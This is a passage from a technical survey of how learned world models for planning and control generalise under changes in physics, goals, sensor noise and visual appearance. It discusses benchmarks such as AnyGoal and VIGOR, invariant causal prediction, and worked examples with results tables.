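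Some of the largest drops in success occurred before anyone changed a factor. LeWM, PLDM and DINO-WM succeeded on 94%, 78% and 92% of expert trajectories, but on only 50.8%, 50.8% and 20% of random-policy trajectories, as shown in the table. The MDP is the same in both cases, so no intervention can explain the difference. The models had trained only on expert data, and they most likely did worse because a random policy reaches states that an expert rarely visits. Running the same tests with a planner that uses the true simulator would show whether the new goals are also harder to reach.

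Changing the agent's size alters the motion, since a larger agent touches the block sooner and at a different point. A model could in principle detect the new size in the image and adjust. But if the demonstrations contain only one size, they don't show how size affects contact, so a failure is an extrapolation failure. Training on small and large agents and testing on medium ones would show whether the model can learn the relationship at all.

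Changing the background colour may lower success because the encoder produces features that the predictor has never received. The effect looks more like a causal failure, since colour has no influence on the motion, but if the background never varied in training, the model had no correlation between colour and motion to learn. One test would be to render each changed scene again in the standard colours and feed those images to the model. If success recovers, the fault is in the encoder.

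Prediction error was a poor indicator of which plans would fail. In 256 trials for each of four degrees of shift, LeWM's errors on successful and failed plans largely overlapped, as did PLDM's. This may be because the planner executed all 25 steps of a sequence before taking a new observation, so a small error at the moment of contact could make a plan fail without adding much to the average error.

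### Longer ropes and larger cloths

In *ACWM-Phys*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured prediction errors without a planner. They trained a video model to generate future frames from a first frame and a sequence of actions, then changed one aspect of each of eight simulated scenes. The errors below are multiplied by 1,000 and cover only the moving parts of the picture.

| Scene | Change | Error in familiar scenes | Error after the change |
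| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pushing cubes | Number of cubes | 11.43 | 7.47 |
| Stacking cubes | Target placement | 10.93 | 13.40 |
| Pushing a rope | Rope length | 2.61 | 12.86 |
| Moving a cloth | Cloth size | 63.68 | 93.67 |
| Pushing sand | More particles | 6.22 | 15.54 |
| Pouring water | Water level | 11.81 | 14.21 |
| Seven-joint arm | Wider range of goals | 13.45 | 53.80 |
| Two-link arm | New goal regions | 5.63 | 8.89 |

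Xue and colleagues conclude that the model still relies heavily on visual patterns and has not fully learned the physics. That may be true, but we would also expect these numbers from a model that has learned the physics of short ropes and has no data on long ones. Part of the increase may come from the scene rather than a failure of transfer, since a large cloth folds in more complicated ways than a small one and may be harder for any model to predict. The error for cubes went down, which suggests that the measure depends partly on the scene. A second model trained on large cloths would provide a reference, and the difference between the two models' errors on large cloths would be the prediction equivalent of regret.

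### The FourRooms study

Mesbah and Wu used their grid of rooms, each 13 cells wide, to test world models on new locations and layouts under the same rules of movement. They trained two kinds of agent, Dyna-Q and TD-MPC, in one room for 100,000 steps, froze them, and measured how well their world models predicted single steps in three other rooms. Dyna-Q learns a model of its observations and uses it to generate extra training data. TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2, predicts its own internal state and plans with those predictions.

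Each agent received one of three types of observation:

- its global coordinates and direction
- its direction and the distances to the nearest obstacle or wall ahead, behind, to the left and to the right
- all of these together

The measure is a log error gap,

G = log₁₀(error in the test room / average error in the training room)

so 0 means no deterioration and 1 means ten times the error. It compares each model with itself, because Dyna-Q's errors and TD-MPC's are in different units.

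With global coordinates, both agents' errors grew in the new rooms, and they grew most where the coordinates were furthest from those in training. The errors were much more stable with distances, and using both kinds of information gave results in between.

Suppose the agent faces a wall four cells away, first in the training room and then in an identical room 26 cells to the east. The distances are the same in both rooms, so a model that uses them makes the same correct prediction in both. But the global x coordinate changes from, say, 9 to 35. Mesbah and Wu rescale coordinates to lie between −1 and 1, so if the training room covers x = 0 to 12, a network given global coordinates has only received values between −0.67 and −0.51, and now it receives −0.22. One step forward changes the rescaled coordinate by 0.013, so even a slight error in extrapolation is larger than the movement the network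 has to predict.

Another disadvantage of global coordinates is that a model given nothing else must learn where each particular wall is, for example that moving east fails at x = 12. The coordinate predicts the blocked move because the wall happens to be there, much as colour predicted motion in the workshop. In the new room the wall is somewhere else, and the model can't tell where from its observations.

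Mesbah and Wu ran controls that moved the room by 26 or 39 cells without changing its layout. Models given global coordinates became less accurate the farther the room moved, while models given distances stayed fairly stable. Another control changed the obstacles but not the location. Models given global coordinates inevitably make errors near the new obstacles, because their observations don't include obstacles.

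These controls separate the effect of a change of location from that of a change of layout, but they don't show whether an error comes from unfamiliar coordinates or memorised walls. Comparing errors across cells could separate these two causes. In the middle of an empty area, the correct prediction is always one step forward, so an error there is a failure to extrapolate to unfamiliar coordinates. An error that occurs only beside walls, or where a wall used to be, points to memorised walls.

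The in-between result for the combined observation is also ambiguous. The model may have used the coordinates when the distances would have been enough, which would be a causal failure. But Dyna-Q must also predict the next coordinates, and errors in those count towards the total. Scoring only the predicted distances would show which explanation is right.

Mesbah and Wu call the distances an optimistic reference because they chose them for being insensitive to location. TD-MPC did not learn an equally stable description on its own. Linear readouts of direction and local position, fitted to its internal state in the training room, sometimes failed in other rooms.

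### Supplying the missing property

Unlike colour and layout, mass and friction usually can't be seen in a single image. In *PhysiCalWorld*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) varied such hidden properties in four simulated tasks. They trained DINO-WM on 135 settings and tested it on 15 new ones, with 75 planning problems per task. As a control, they trained another version that received the true values of these properties.

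| Task | Hidden property | DINO-WM | DINO-WM with true values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push-T | Block's centre of mass | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| Two-link arm | Damping in the joints | 52.0% | 86.7% |
| Bouncing a ball into a cup | Energy lost in the bounce | 44.0% | 86.7% |
| Sliding a puck to a target | Mass, friction and air drag | 26.7% | 66.7% |

In three of the four tasks, then, much of the failure came from missing information. In Push-T the difference is only five problems out of 75, too few to support a firm conclusion. (The method that Luo and colleagues propose extracts the hidden property from a short clip of the robot handling the object, and raised success in all four tasks.)

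The true values did not help outside the training range. When Luo and colleagues set the damping of the arm's first joint below or above the values used in training, the model given the true values predicted sharply worse. This model received the damping itself rather than a correlated stand-in, so this is a clear extrapolation failure. The predictions of the version that inferred the damping from a clip worsened less. The researchers suggest that this version had learned patterns of motion and depended less on particular numbers.

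Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Semigroup-JEPA*, derive how quickly such errors can grow. Their model receives the strength of gravity as an input. For a simplified linear version of it, in free flight, the one-step error at gravity g is at most

E · √(1 + (g − μ)²/σ²)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of gravity in training, and E depends on how well the model fits its training data. In some of their experiments μ was 4 and σ was 0.5. The square root is then 1.4 at g = 4.5 but 10 at g = 9. This is an upper limit, so the actual error may be much smaller.

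They also checked that the network used its gravity input by giving it false values for gravity while keeping the recorded trajectories the same. Its error was lowest with the true value and generally grew as the false value moved further away. Any study with an explicit physical input could include this simple control.

They also tested the representation separately from the law of motion. They froze two image encoders, each trained with a different type of predictor, and trained new predictors on top. One encoder gave an error about 12% lower than the other whichever new predictor they used, which suggests that its advantage came from the features it extracted. However, the paper's introduction describes another replacement test in which only the predictor mattered, so the source of the advantage remains uncertain.

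### Does the prediction change in the right way?

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, compare how a model's forecast and the true outcome change when a physical property changes. In their simulator, a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. They hold the starting state and all but one property constant, and estimate how much the forecast and the true outcome each change with that property. The forecast's change divided by the true change is 1 if the two match and 0 if the forecast doesn't change. If extra drag shortens the true glide by 10 cm and the forecast glide by 5 cm, the ratio is 0.5.

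One model scored 1.04 for the effect of drag on gliding objects, even though a linear readout could only partly recover drag from its internal state. Another model had extra training targets that made drag almost perfectly readable, yet it wrongly predicted that objects with more drag would glide further. Extrapolation probably doesn't explain this error, because Tan and colleagues did not set out to test values beyond the training range.

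The same model's predictions of a push's effect varied with mass only a quarter as much as the true effect did. Tan and colleagues then froze the model's internal state and trained new output networks on top of it. They measured error on a scale where 0 is exact and 1 is the error from predicting that the choice of push makes no difference. An output network trained as usual to predict the future state had an error of 0.34, and giving it the true physical parameters barely helped. Training it directly on the difference between the results of two pushes reduced the error to 0.19, with no extra information about the object.

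## What happens when only the goal changes?

A new goal changes only the reward, whereas a heavier block changes the dynamics. A policy may still need retraining for a new goal, as it did for the *CausalWorld* agents trained on a single goal. But an agent that plans with a correct world model should need only the new reward function.

*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a world model that still works when only the goal changes. The model, PLDM, learned from 3 million steps of a dot wandering around two rooms. Sobal and colleagues then replaced the usual task of reaching a goal with escaping from a second dot that chased the agent. They made the planner maximise the predicted distance to the chaser instead of minimising the distance to a goal, and the agent evaded the chaser without further training.

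The dot wandered without a goal, so its data covered many kinds of movement. When Sobal and colleagues kept the same amount of data but included no trajectories through the door, the success rate for goals in the other room fell from 80% to 34%, even though the physics was the same.

### How the training goal shapes the data

Most demonstrations come from someone pursuing a goal. In Push-T, an expert that is far from the block nearly always moves towards it. The records contain many positions far from the block and movements in every direction, but rarely show the expert moving away from the block when it is already far away. A model can fit such records well while ignoring the action, as in the earlier example where the expert's every push reached the goal. *Learning World Models for Unconstrained Goal Navigation* describes a related weakness in learned models, which struggle with transitions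 that run backwards along a recorded path or connect two separate paths.

Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, measure how much a model's predictions improve when it receives the action. They prove that this improvement can't exceed the mutual information between action and next state, given the current state, in the data used for the measurement. If those data come from an expert who always takes the same action in a given state, the limit is zero.

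The theorem doesn't show that a model trained on such data must fail elsewhere. The rule "new position = old position + push" also has zero error on the expert's data, and it is right for every push.

### Eight new goals in AnyGoal

Nam and colleagues built the AnyGoal benchmark to test models on new goals without changing the physics. It has four base tasks and eight variants, with 400 recorded episodes per variant.

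| Base task | Free-space variant | Contact-rich variants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TwoRoom: go through a gap to a target | TR-Route: follow a triangular route | |
| Push-T: push a T-shaped block onto a target | Avoid-T: go to a corner without touching the block | Stack-T: put the block on the target the opposite way round. Antigoal: push the block off the target |
| Insert-Peg: put a peg into a slot | Avoid-Peg: move around the box without touching the peg | Extract-Peg: pull the peg out and carry it away |
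| Cube: pick up a cube and move it | Cube-Hop: move and turn the gripper but leave the cube alone | Cube-Diagonal: grip the cube by opposite edges |

Nam and colleagues checked each factor, such as the agent's position, the block's angle or the action, against the base task's data in three ways:

- The values had to lie within the range that occurred in training.
- At least 95% had to be no further from the training average than 99% of the training data are, by a distance that allows for correlations within the factor.
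- At least 95% had to lie where the training data are at least as dense as around their own sparsest 1%.

All eight variants passed. A separate density test covered the action and the whole state together, which is 33 numbers for the peg tasks. Low overlap on this test means that the variant combines familiar values in ways that were rare in training.

The models were trained only on the base tasks. LeWM, DINO-WM and the Sensorimotor World Model (SMWM) are JEPA-style models, which predict the features of future images. SMWM's training also requires that the action be recoverable from two consecutive sets of features. DriftWorld and IRASim are generative models, which produce the future images themselves. Three further predictors, simplified versions of those in LeWM, DINO-WM and DriftWorld, received the true state from the simulator instead of images.

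Each goal was a state that a recorded trajectory had reached 25 steps after the start. The planner had 50 steps, so every goal was achievable. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the three true-state predictors in the order just mentioned.

| Task | LeWM | SMWM | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | IRASim | True state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TwoRoom (base) | 89 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 76 | 100 / 99 / 100 |
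| TR-Route | 81 | 100 | 100 | 73 | 62 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Push-T (base) | 85 | 85 | 74 | 43 | 5 | 93 / 92 / 89 |
| Avoid-T | 27 | 85 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 100 / 99 / 99 |
| Stack-T | 46 | 32 | 41 | 19 | 4 | 71 / 67 / 54 |
| Antigoal | 57 | 51 | 42 | 14 | 5 | 81 / 81 / 76 |
| Insert-Peg (base) | 27 | 70 | 35 | 63 | 2 | 74 / 71 / 71 |
| Avoid-Peg | 28 | 74 | 37 | 69 | 35 | 92 / 89 / 81 |
| Extract-Peg | 6 | 24 | 11 | 19 | 9 | 17 / 25 / 19 |
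| Cube (base) | 31 | 73 | 60 | 31 | 11 | 30 / 21 / 25 |
| Cube-Hop | 7 | 75 | 89 | 49 | 6 | 95 / 58 / 79 |
| Cube-Diagonal | 27 | 52 | 55 | 35 | 7 | 19 / 11 / 19 |

Most of these rates look like the results of 150 trials, which would make the standard error at most about 4 percentage points.

### From Push-T to Avoid-T

Avoid-T looks easier than Push-T, since the agent only has to move to a corner and leave the block alone. Yet LeWM's success rate fell from 85% to 27% and DINO-WM's from 74% to 11%. DriftWorld never succeeded. (Neither did IRASim, but it had managed only 5% on Push-T itself.)

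Nam and colleagues suggest that the models learned the expert's habit of approaching the block instead of learning the effect of each action. This can't be the whole explanation, because SMWM and all three true-state predictors trained on equally one-sided demonstrations and had no trouble with Avoid-T.

Images add another difficulty, because the encoder can be misled by a picture that combines a familiar agent position and a familiar block position in a new way. But DINO-WM's pretrained encoder never learned from the Push-T demonstrations, so a biased encoder isn't necessary for failure either. The model's predictor still had to handle combinations of features it had rarely or never received.

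### Free space and contact

Supplying the true state rules out misread images as a cause of failure. With it, planning stayed about the same or improved in all four free-space variants and got worse in nearly every contact-rich case. The first predictor, for example, scored 93% on Push-T, 100% on Avoid-T and 71% on Stack-T. On the peg tasks, its score of 74% rose to 92% when it had to avoid the peg and fell to 17% when it had to extract the peg.

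The next table shows each model's prediction error over five environment steps divided by its error on the base task, so 1 means no change.

| Variant | LeWM | SMWM | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | IRASim | True state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TR-Route | 1.1 | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.05 / 1.0 / 0.01 |
| Avoid-T | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 1.2 / 1.3 / 1.3 |
| Stack-T | 8.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 476 / 116 / 70 |
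| Antigoal | 4.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 52 / 13 / 20 |
| Avoid-Peg | 6.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 / 0.62 / 0.08 |
| Extract-Peg | 4.4 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 54 / 20 / 3.6 |
| Cube-Hop | 23 | 84 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 14 / 30 / 0.06 |
| Cube-Diagonal | 1.7 | 5.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.97 | 940 / 1,026 / 0.58 |

In contact-rich variants, the errors of the true-state predictors often grew by one to three orders of magnitude. Some of the largest ratios are partly due to tiny errors on the base task. On Cube-Diagonal, the first predictor's error rose from 0.000056 to about 0.053, while the third predictor's fell from 0.052 to about 0.030, a ratio of 0.58. After the goal changed, the two errors differed by less than a factor of two.

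Contact also makes planning harder, even with an accurate model. In open space, many routes lead to a corner, so a planner can tolerate an inaccurate model, but far fewer action sequences turn a block to the right angle. Planning with the true simulator would show how much of the drop comes from the search rather than from model error.

### When prediction and planning disagree

Lower prediction error did not always mean better planning. On TR-Route, DriftWorld's error was 1% of its error on TwoRoom, but its success rate fell from 90% to 73%. On Avoid-T, its error fell by 29%, but its success rate dropped from 43% to zero. On Cube-Hop, the first true-state predictor's error rose 14-fold while its success rate rose from 30% to 95%, and the second's error rose 30-fold while its success rate rose from 21% to 58%.

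TR-Route is informative because only the agent's position varies, so familiar positions produce familiar pictures. Nam and colleagues suggest that learned features can distort the distances that a planner relies on, even when the model predicts those features accurately. (SMWM and DINO-WM stayed at 100%, so this doesn't affect every model that works from images.)

DriftWorld's planner compares predicted and desired images pixel by pixel, which may explain its failure on Avoid-T. If the agent is a small dot, two images with the dot in different places differ by the same number of pixels whether the dots are close together or far apart, so the planner gets almost no guidance until they overlap. A large block that partly covers its target gives a more useful signal. Planning with the true simulator and the same pixel comparison could test this explanation.

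The choice of distance can also hurt a planner that has the true state. On the base Cube task, SMWM succeeded 73% of the time, while the true-state predictors succeeded at most 30% of the time. Their planner measured distance to the whole goal state, including the cube's orientation and the gripper's velocity, although neither counted towards success.

### Testing whether the model uses the action

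To look for models that ignore the action, Nam and colleagues keep the state s fixed and replace the recorded action a with each action a′ from a fixed set A:

S(s) = (1/|A|) · Σ ‖φ(s, a) − φ(s, a′)‖

Here φ is the model's internal representation of its prediction, and the sum runs over the actions in A. For Push-T, A contains nine actions, eight that move the agent in different directions and one that leaves it still.

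LeWM was less sensitive in regions where the goal tightly constrained the expert. These were where the expert headed for the gap in TwoRoom and where it approached the block in Push-T. For the cube, they were low gripper positions, where the expert mostly moved vertically.

A correct prediction can have low sensitivity, because sometimes the action matters less. Suppose the recorded push is 4 and the alternatives are 0, 2 and 4. For a block with m = 1, a correct model predicts movements that differ from the original by 4, 2 and 0, so its sensitivity is 2. For a block with m = 2, the correct sensitivity is only 1. High sensitivity also doesn't prove that a prediction is correct, since a model that predicts movement in the wrong direction still scores 2 on the block with m = 1.

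A better test compares the model's response with what actually happens, as Tan and colleagues' ratio does for physical properties. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) shuffle the actions among the records and divide the resulting prediction error by the original error. They treat a ratio below 1.1 as a sign that the model ignores the action, though the ratio is also close to 1 if the action has no real effect. They trained their model on 200 simulated tasks with very unequal amounts of video. When they continued training while sampling equally from every task, the ratio rose by 0.29 on average.

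### When familiar parts are enough

In Nam and colleagues' account, each part of the next state has its own mechanism, which uses only some of the variables. A model can therefore handle a new combination of variable values as long as each mechanism's inputs stay within their training support.

Take a robot on a grid with two mechanisms, x′ = x + a_x and y′ = y + a_y. The training goal is in the middle, and the records contain two kinds of move:

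| Start | x | y | a_x | a_y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower left | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Upper right | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 |

A new goal requires the robot to move right and down from (0, 3). This combination of position and move never occurred in training. But the first mechanism was trained on x = 0 with a_x = +1, and the second on y = 3 with a_y = −1, so a model with these two mechanisms correctly predicts (1, 2).

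Moving right from x = 3, however, is a combination the first mechanism has never received, although the position and the action are each familiar. Checking each factor separately would not catch this. If there is a wall just beyond x = 3, the records contain no evidence of it.

The model must also have learned which inputs each mechanism uses. In these records a_x always equals a_y, so the rule x′ = x + a_y fits them perfectly, but for the move from (0, 3) it predicts x′ = −1. As with the painted blocks, familiar inputs alone don't solve this problem. Nam and colleagues therefore assume that training has identified the right mechanisms, and that the model can tell whether free motion, contact or a grasp applies. The total error is then at most the square root of the sum of the mechanisms' squared errors. With errors of 0.03 and 0.04, for example, the limit is 0.05.

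The condition helps explain why contact is harder. In free motion, the agent's next position depends on its current position and the action. Once the agent touches the T-shaped block, the block's movement depends on both their positions, the block's angle and the action, so a new goal can more easily produce an unfamiliar input. In Cube-Diagonal, the gripper meets the cube's edges instead of its faces, which Nam and colleagues describe as a novel contact regime. Failure there may be due to poor extrapolation, even though every factor passed its check.

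*MoCoDA* (Pitis, Creager and colleagues, 2022) had already tested the idea of local support with a simulated robot that sweeps boxes with a hook. In every recorded trajectory, the robot swept exactly one of two boxes to one side of the table. The new goal was to have both boxes on the same side. The method creates new combinations whose local inputs are familiar, uses a world model to predict what follows, and trains a policy on the results.

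With one learning algorithm, a policy trained on the original records succeeded 0.7% of the time. Adding predictions from a factored model raised this to 39%, or 84% when the new data covered the possible box positions evenly. With an unfactored model, the corresponding rates were 29% and 26%. The experimenters specified which variables interact in each situation, so the factored model didn't have to learn this.

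In a simpler navigation task, the unfactored model had lower error on the recorded distribution (0.0014 against 0.0023) but almost three times the error on new combinations (0.0095 against 0.0033).

### Collecting data for goals not yet chosen

If some actions are rare in the data, a learner can give them more weight. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) describes a training loss that does this, similar to the inverse propensity weights used for the robot on two floors. If the actions never occur in the data, one can return to the same state in a simulator and try them, as *OpenWAM* (2026) does.

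To choose new experiments, Bateman and colleagues reward the data-collecting agent for taking actions with distinctive effects and for visiting states that are rare in the recorded data. They trained world models on Push-T and tested them on movements from a weak imitation policy and from a policy that pushes the block away from its target. The scores below are the fraction of the agent's or block's pixels that the model predicted correctly over 33 steps.

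| Training episodes | Agent, imitation policy | Agent, pushing away | Block, pushing away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 expert | 0.267 | 0.297 | 0.190 |
| 300,000 expert | 0.275 | 0.332 | 0.282 |
| 3,000 expert + 500 targeted | 0.485 | 0.375 | 0.201 |
| 3,000 with recoveries from errors | 0.315 | 0.396 | 0.276 |

A hundredfold increase in expert data barely improved predictions of the agent's position under the imitation policy, while 500 targeted episodes improved them greatly. However, the targeted episodes did little to improve predictions of the block under the reversed goal. The 300,000 expert episodes improved those predictions much more, but 3,000 episodes that included recoveries from errors did about as well as the 300,000.

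## What happens when noise or irrelevant features change?

An environment can become noisier, or just look different, while the masses and goals stay the same. Whether the agent should respond depends on which part of the environment changed.

| What changes | Example | Does the best policy change? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomness in the transitions | Some pushes fail or go too far | Sometimes, depending on how the noise acts |
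| Noise in the sensor | Position readings become unreliable | Not as a rule for the true position, but often as a rule for the readings |
| A feature with no effect on reward | New wallpaper behind the robot | No |

In the earlier block task, pushes that sometimes failed left the best push unchanged, while pushes that sometimes went twice as far made it better to aim short. An unreliable sensor can also make it better to aim short. Put the goal at 4 and let a block with m = 1 start at 0 or 1 with equal probability. A block that overshoots still can't return. The sensor reports the starting position, but with probability q it gives the wrong one of the two. When it reads 0, the agent has two sensible options:

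- Push with 4. The block arrives if the reading is right and overshoots if it is wrong, for an expected return of 1 − q.
- Push with 3. The block arrives if it was really at 1. Otherwise it stops at 3 and needs a second push, so the expected return is 0.9·(1 − q) + q.

With a perfect sensor, the agent should push with 4. Once q exceeds 1/11, or about 9%, it should push with 3 whatever the reading.

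With new wallpaper, the difficulty is to learn a representation that ignores it without also ignoring something that matters.

### Many observations of one hidden state

The block MDP formalizes this problem. It has hidden states, actions, a transition function, rewards and an emission function q(x|s), which gives the probability of observation x in state s. Each observation can come from only one state, so the observations fall into blocks, one for each state. In the families that Zhang and colleagues study, the environments differ only in their emission functions. If the same observation can occur in two environments, it must come from the same hidden state in both.

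Changing the wallpaper can satisfy this condition, but adding 1 to every sensor reading breaks it. A reading of 4 would mean position 4 in one environment and position 3 in the other. For such cases, Zhang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error of any value estimates that use one shared representation. The bound rises with how uncertain the state's value remains after an observation.

A good representation should treat all pictures of the same state alike. Bisimulation defines which states count as the same. Two states are bisimilar if, for every action, they have the same expected reward and the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. For a dishwashing robot, two views of a kitchen with the same dirty dishes in the same places are equivalent, whatever the wallpaper. A representation that keeps enough information to predict rewards and the next state's representation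 is called a model-irrelevance abstraction.

### Invariant causal prediction in two labs

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) proposed comparing several environments to find out which variables a learner should keep. Its method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), fits a regression with every subset of the candidate variables. It accepts a subset if the coefficients and the error distribution are the same in every environment, then returns the variables that appear in every accepted subset.

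Suppose two labs push identical blocks. In both, a hidden fan is equally likely to blow with or against each push, which adds 1 to or subtracts 1 from the distance the block moves. Each lab also has a lamp that is either on (+1) or off (−1). In lab 1, the lamp is wired to come on when the fan blows with the push, but in lab 2 it is wired to come on when the fan blows against the push. Lab 1 uses pushes of 2 and 4 equally often, and lab 2 uses pushes of 4 and 6 equally often.

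| Inputs | Best fit in lab 1 | Best fit in lab 2 | Same relation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 5 | No |
| Push | push, with errors of ±1 | push, with errors of ±1 | Yes |
| Lamp | 3 + lamp | 5 − lamp | No |
| Push and lamp | push + lamp | push − lamp | No |

The push's coefficient is 1 in both labs, but the lamp's changes from +1 to −1, so ICP keeps the push and drops the lamp.

An ordinary regression on the pooled records might keep both the push and the lamp as predictors. If three quarters of the records come from lab 1, the pooled fit is push + 0.5·lamp, which has a mean squared error of 2.25 in lab 2. The push alone has an error of 1 in either lab. But dropping the lamp discards useful information, because a robot given the lab's identity could use the lamp to predict every movement exactly.

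### Working backwards from the reward

Zhang and colleagues adapted ICP to reinforcement learning in 2020. For observations that consist of a list of variables, the linear version of their method works as follows:

1. Record transitions in several environments and label each with its environment.
2. Run ICP with the reward as the target, and keep the variables it returns.
3. Take each kept variable as a new target, and run ICP again to find what predicts its next value.
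4. Repeat until no new variables appear.

Repeated tests give more chances for a false result, so with n variables the method divides the permitted error rate by n. The search also grows quickly, from 1,024 subsets with ten variables to more than a billion with thirty.

Like *AdaRL*, the method has to use more than the reward's direct causes. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the reward depends on the cart's position and the pole's angle. To predict the return, the agent also needs their velocities, which determine the next position and angle.

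The central theorem is that the reward's causal ancestors (its direct causes, their causes, and so on) form a model-irrelevance abstraction for every environment in the family. It assumes the block condition, and that the variables in the next observation are independent of one another given the current observation. It also assumes that each environment results from an intervention on one variable that is not an ancestor of the reward.

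The reward depends only on variables in the set. Every cause of a variable in the set is also in the set, so the next values of these variables depend only on their current values and the action. The interventions change only variables outside the set. The reward function and the transition function for the set are therefore the same in every environment.

The theorem guarantees that the set works, but ICP can find it only if the training environments contain suitable interventions. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* states that ICP needs at least one environment with an intervention on each variable, or a particular kind of intervention on all of them at once.

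### A version for images, and the 2020 experiments

Pixels don't come as a list of meaningful variables, so Zhang and colleagues also trained a neural network. One encoder, φ, produces a representation that all environments share, and another part of the network represents what is specific to each environment. Each representation has its own transition model, and a decoder combines their predictions to reconstruct the next image. A classifier tries to identify the environment from φ(x) alone, while φ learns to make this impossible. The network minimises

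J = image error + α_R · reward error − α_C · H(C(φ))

where H(C(φ)) is the entropy of the classifier's answer, which is highest when the classifier is guessing. The weights α_R and α_C set the importance of each term.

The simulation with a noisy third variable, described earlier, tested the linear version. Its three training environments differed in the noise of their transitions. The other experiments used two training environments each:

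- **Background colour.** The network learned to predict images of a simulated running cheetah against two backgrounds. On new backgrounds its error was lower than that of a model trained on the pooled data, and lower than that of the same method with only one training environment.
- **Camera angle.** Networks learned to imitate an expert cheetah from two camera angles. From a new angle, the error of the invariant method grew during training, but more slowly than for the baselines trained on one environment or on pooled data.
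- **A misleading copy.** In a cart-and-pole task, the agent received an extra input that was a multiple of one of the true state variables. The factor was 1 and 2 in training and 3 in the test. The experimenters also added noise to the true variable, so the copy was the cleaner signal. The invariant method had a much smaller gap between training and test performance than the model-free algorithm SAC trained on both environments.

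Another method tested, invariant risk minimisation, looks for a representation with the same best predictor in every environment. It was hard to tune. In the cart-and-pole task it learned nothing until its penalty weight was reduced to 0.01. The original work on images of digits used 1,000.

These experiments showed that a few environments can be enough to remove a simple distraction. They did not test changes to the physics, which the theorem excludes.

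### When invariance removes too little or too much

ICP can return nothing when the environments differ too little. If both labs use pushes of 2 and 4, movements have the same distribution in both, so the subset with no inputs passes. ICP returns only the inputs shared by every accepted subset, so it returns none.

If the labs use different pushes but wire the lamp the same way, the subset containing both push and lamp also passes the invariance test. ICP still returns only the push, because it is the only variable in every accepted subset. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* suggests returning the largest accepted subset in some circumstances, which here would include the lamp. The neural version can also keep the lamp, since a lamp that behaves identically in both labs doesn't help the classifier tell them apart.

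ICP can find what causes the target only if the target's own mechanism is the same in every environment. If half the pushes start to fail in lab 2, for example, the same push leads to a different distribution of movements there, and no subset of variables passes the invariance test.

Zhang and colleagues add that the variables ICP finds, even when correct, no longer form a valid abstraction if the environments differ by interventions on the reward's ancestors. For example, if the environments differ in mass, no transition function based on position alone fits them all.

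A property that varies between labs can still be useful. Suppose there is no fan, lab 1 has light blocks (m = 1), lab 2 has heavy ones (m = 2), and the mass is visible from the block's size. The relation "movement = push/mass" is the same in both labs, so a nonlinear version of ICP can accept push and mass together. The linear version can't, because the coefficient of push is 1 in lab 1 and 1/2 in lab 2.

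The neural method's classifier instead checks whether the representation has the same distribution in both labs. A representation that includes the mass reveals the lab every time, so φ can lower its loss by discarding the mass. In training, the lab-specific parts can make up for the missing mass, but a new lab has no trained part of its own.

Mass belongs in the model because it affects motion in the same way across environments, even when its value changes. *AdaRL*, described earlier, handles such properties better than methods that try to remove them because it represents them as change factors.

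### ReCoRe

A designer can alter the training images directly instead of using several environments to infer which features are irrelevant. *ReCoRe* (Poudel, Pandya and colleagues, 2024) did this with a world model based on DreamerV2, a predecessor of DreamerV3. It made two altered versions of each image by shifting it slightly, blurring it, changing its colours, converting it to grey or blanking out patches. A contrastive loss then trained the model to represent the two versions similarly and different images differently.

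The model also had to predict depth, the distance to every visible surface. Depth helps a robot navigate and doesn't depend on wallpaper or paint. The model needed true depth measurements only during training.

The agents navigated to a given point in simulated homes. They trained in five homes for 500,000 steps and were then tested in three new homes with new textures.

| Method | Success rate |
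| --- | --- |
| DreamerV2 | 1.5% |
| DreamerV2 with altered images | 13.0% |
| DreamerV2 with features from Grounding DINO, a large pretrained vision model | 50.0% |
| ReCoRe | 59.7% |
| ReCoRe without depth prediction | 0.8% |
| ReCoRe that reconstructs colour images instead of depth | 19.2% |
| ReCoRe without the contrastive loss, but with altered images | 22.1% |

Neither part of ReCoRe was enough on its own. Without depth prediction, the representation collapsed and lost the information needed for navigation. After 100,000 steps, ReCoRe and the pretrained features were nearly tied, at 36.0% and 37.1%. ReCoRe reached 71.9% after 500,000 steps in scans of five real homes, compared with 60.3% for the pretrained features.

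These results don't isolate the effect of appearance, because the new homes differed from the training homes in layout as well as texture. The comparison also includes no success rates for the training homes, so DreamerV2's 1.5% could mean that it never learned to navigate, rather than that it failed to transfer.

### Visual distractions in current world models

Newer world models are still sensitive to changes in appearance. In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) trained agents on clean images and tested them with seven kinds of visual change, including new backgrounds, lighting and camera positions. The table gives average returns over six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where the maximum is 1,000, and four robot-arm tasks from Robosuite.

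| Agent | Control Suite | Robosuite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TD-MPC2 (world model) | 599 | 40 |
| DreamerV3 (world model) | 635 | 64 |
| DrQ-v2 (model-free) | 626 | 41 |
| SRM (model-free, built for visual changes) | 752 | 92 |
| VIGOR (based on TD-MPC2) | 778 | 132 |

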